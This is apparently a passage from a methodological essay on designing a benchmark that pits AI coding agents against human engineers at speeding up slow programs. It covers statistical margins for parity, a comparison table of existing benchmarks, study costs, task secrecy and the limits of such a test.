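A study that finds no significant difference between engineers and agents hasn't shown that they are equally good. Suppose an agent beats the engineers on 8 of 20 tasks. That isn't significantly different from an even split, but the 95% confidence interval for the agent's win rate runs from 19% to 64%, so the agent could be much worse than the engineers or clearly better.

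To show parity, the organizers must decide in advance how large a difference they would treat as unimportant. Kelly and colleagues want a study to state whether it aims to show that one side is better, that one side is not much worse than the other, or that the two are about equal. With a margin of 10 percentage points, parity means a win rate between 40% and 60%. If the true rate is 50%, a study needs about 210 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing parity, testing each end of the range at the 5% level. Showing only that the agent's win rate is above 40% takes about 150 tasks. With a margin of 5 points, showing parity takes about 850.

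Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because the choice of margin can decide the conclusion. An interval from 44% to 56% shows parity with a margin of 10 points, but not with a margin of 5. Anyone who has already seen the interval can pick the margin that gives the answer they prefer.

Win rates also don't measure the size of each win. An agent could win half the tasks by 3% and lose the other half by a factor of ten. Parity should therefore require a second margin, for the average ratio between the speeds of the agents' and the engineers' programs. The default margins of Budanaz and colleagues, a factor of 1.2 for ratios and 10 points for success rates, would be a sensible starting point. A company with a $1 million computing bill may want a narrower margin for ratios, since programs that take 1.2 times as long could add $200,000 to that bill.

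### What existing tests provide

None of the five tests in the table meets all these requirements.

| Requirement | GSO | Accelerate Bench | FrontierCS 2 | AtCoder finals | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks sampled from ordinary engineering work | Partly; only successful commits | No; competition programs | No; research papers | No | No; research tasks |
| People do the same tasks with the same time limit | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
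| Scores at several time or cost limits | Agents only | No | Agents only | Provisional scores | Yes |
| Hidden workloads decide the score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | On some tasks |
| Repeated runs of each agent | In some experiments | For 2 of 16 agents | No | No | Yes |
| Engineers working with the agent | No | No | No | No | No |
| Blind review by maintainers | No | No | No | No | No |
| At least 194 tasks | No | No | No | No | No |

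RE-Bench has the closest design, with time budgets of up to eight hours for both people and agents. But its tasks come from machine-learning research, and the agents in the original study are out of date. The AtCoder finals have stronger human competitors and newer agents, but only a few problems per year.

The number of tasks is the easiest of these requirements to meet, since SWE-fficiency and FormulaCode already have more than enough. But neither has engineers work on the same tasks under the same conditions as the models.

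### What it would cost

At $150 an hour, one engineer working 40 hours on each of 194 tasks would cost $1.16 million. The arm in which engineers use the agent would cost another $1.16 million. Five agent runs per task at $30 each would cost about $29,000.

The organizers could save money by allowing 40 hours on only 29 randomly chosen tasks and 8 hours on the other 165. Both human arms would then cost $744,000 in total. This design could still detect a 60% win rate at 8 hours, but at 40 hours it could detect only a win rate of about 75% or higher. Allowing for ties, assigning several engineers to each task or supporting a claim of parity would cost more.

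That is expensive for a university group, but not for a company deciding whether to replace part of a large engineering team. The organizers could also reuse the engineers' results on each program, so testing another agent alone would require only new agent runs. Testing engineers working with that agent would still require new human participants.

### How long it would last

Agents improve quickly, as GSO's scores show, so a study that takes a year to recruit engineers and time their work may describe agents that nobody uses any more. The human results stay useful for longer if the tasks are kept secret. Mang and colleagues have kept more than 100 further tasks private, and the improvement test could similarly release only a few examples.

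The tasks are harder to keep secret when the agent runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives every program during the test. The organizers would need the developer to agree not to train on the programs, and they should replace some of the tasks each year. They would then have to pay engineers to do the new tasks.

Programs also stop working. When Chen and colleagues reran GSO's expert patches, four of the 102 tasks failed to give a usable result on at least one machine. One depended on outside data that had disappeared, and another used a processor instruction that some of the machines lacked. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run human trials of AI. They report that some now use shared task libraries and record exact versions of their test systems. Both practices would help here, although a shared library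 makes it harder to keep tasks secret.

An agent may eventually win nearly every task. The test would then no longer be useful for ranking agents, but it would have settled whether agents match engineers on this kind of work.

### Can one benchmark stand for engineering work?

A serious objection to any such test is that it leaves out much of what engineers do. They notice that a report has become slow before anyone complains, persuade another team to change its database, or find that nobody reads the report and delete it. Deleting the report saves its entire runtime but would earn no points in the test. Requiring a fixed workload and an automatic correctness check also favors agents, which do best on clearly specified tasks.

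This is a good reason not to describe the result as a comparison of agents with engineers in general. The test is still useful, because companies already have many slow programs with known workloads and need to decide who should work on them. If 60% of the sampled complaints never became tasks, readers can see how much of the work the result leaves out.

Separate results for web services, databases, scientific programs and graphics-processor code would be more useful to most readers than one overall score, but less certain. If 50 of 200 tasks involve web services, the test can reliably detect an agent's advantage on them only if its true win rate is at least about 70%. Showing that the advantage is larger for web services than for databases is harder still. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing for a difference between groups takes about four times as many participants as testing for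 an overall effect.
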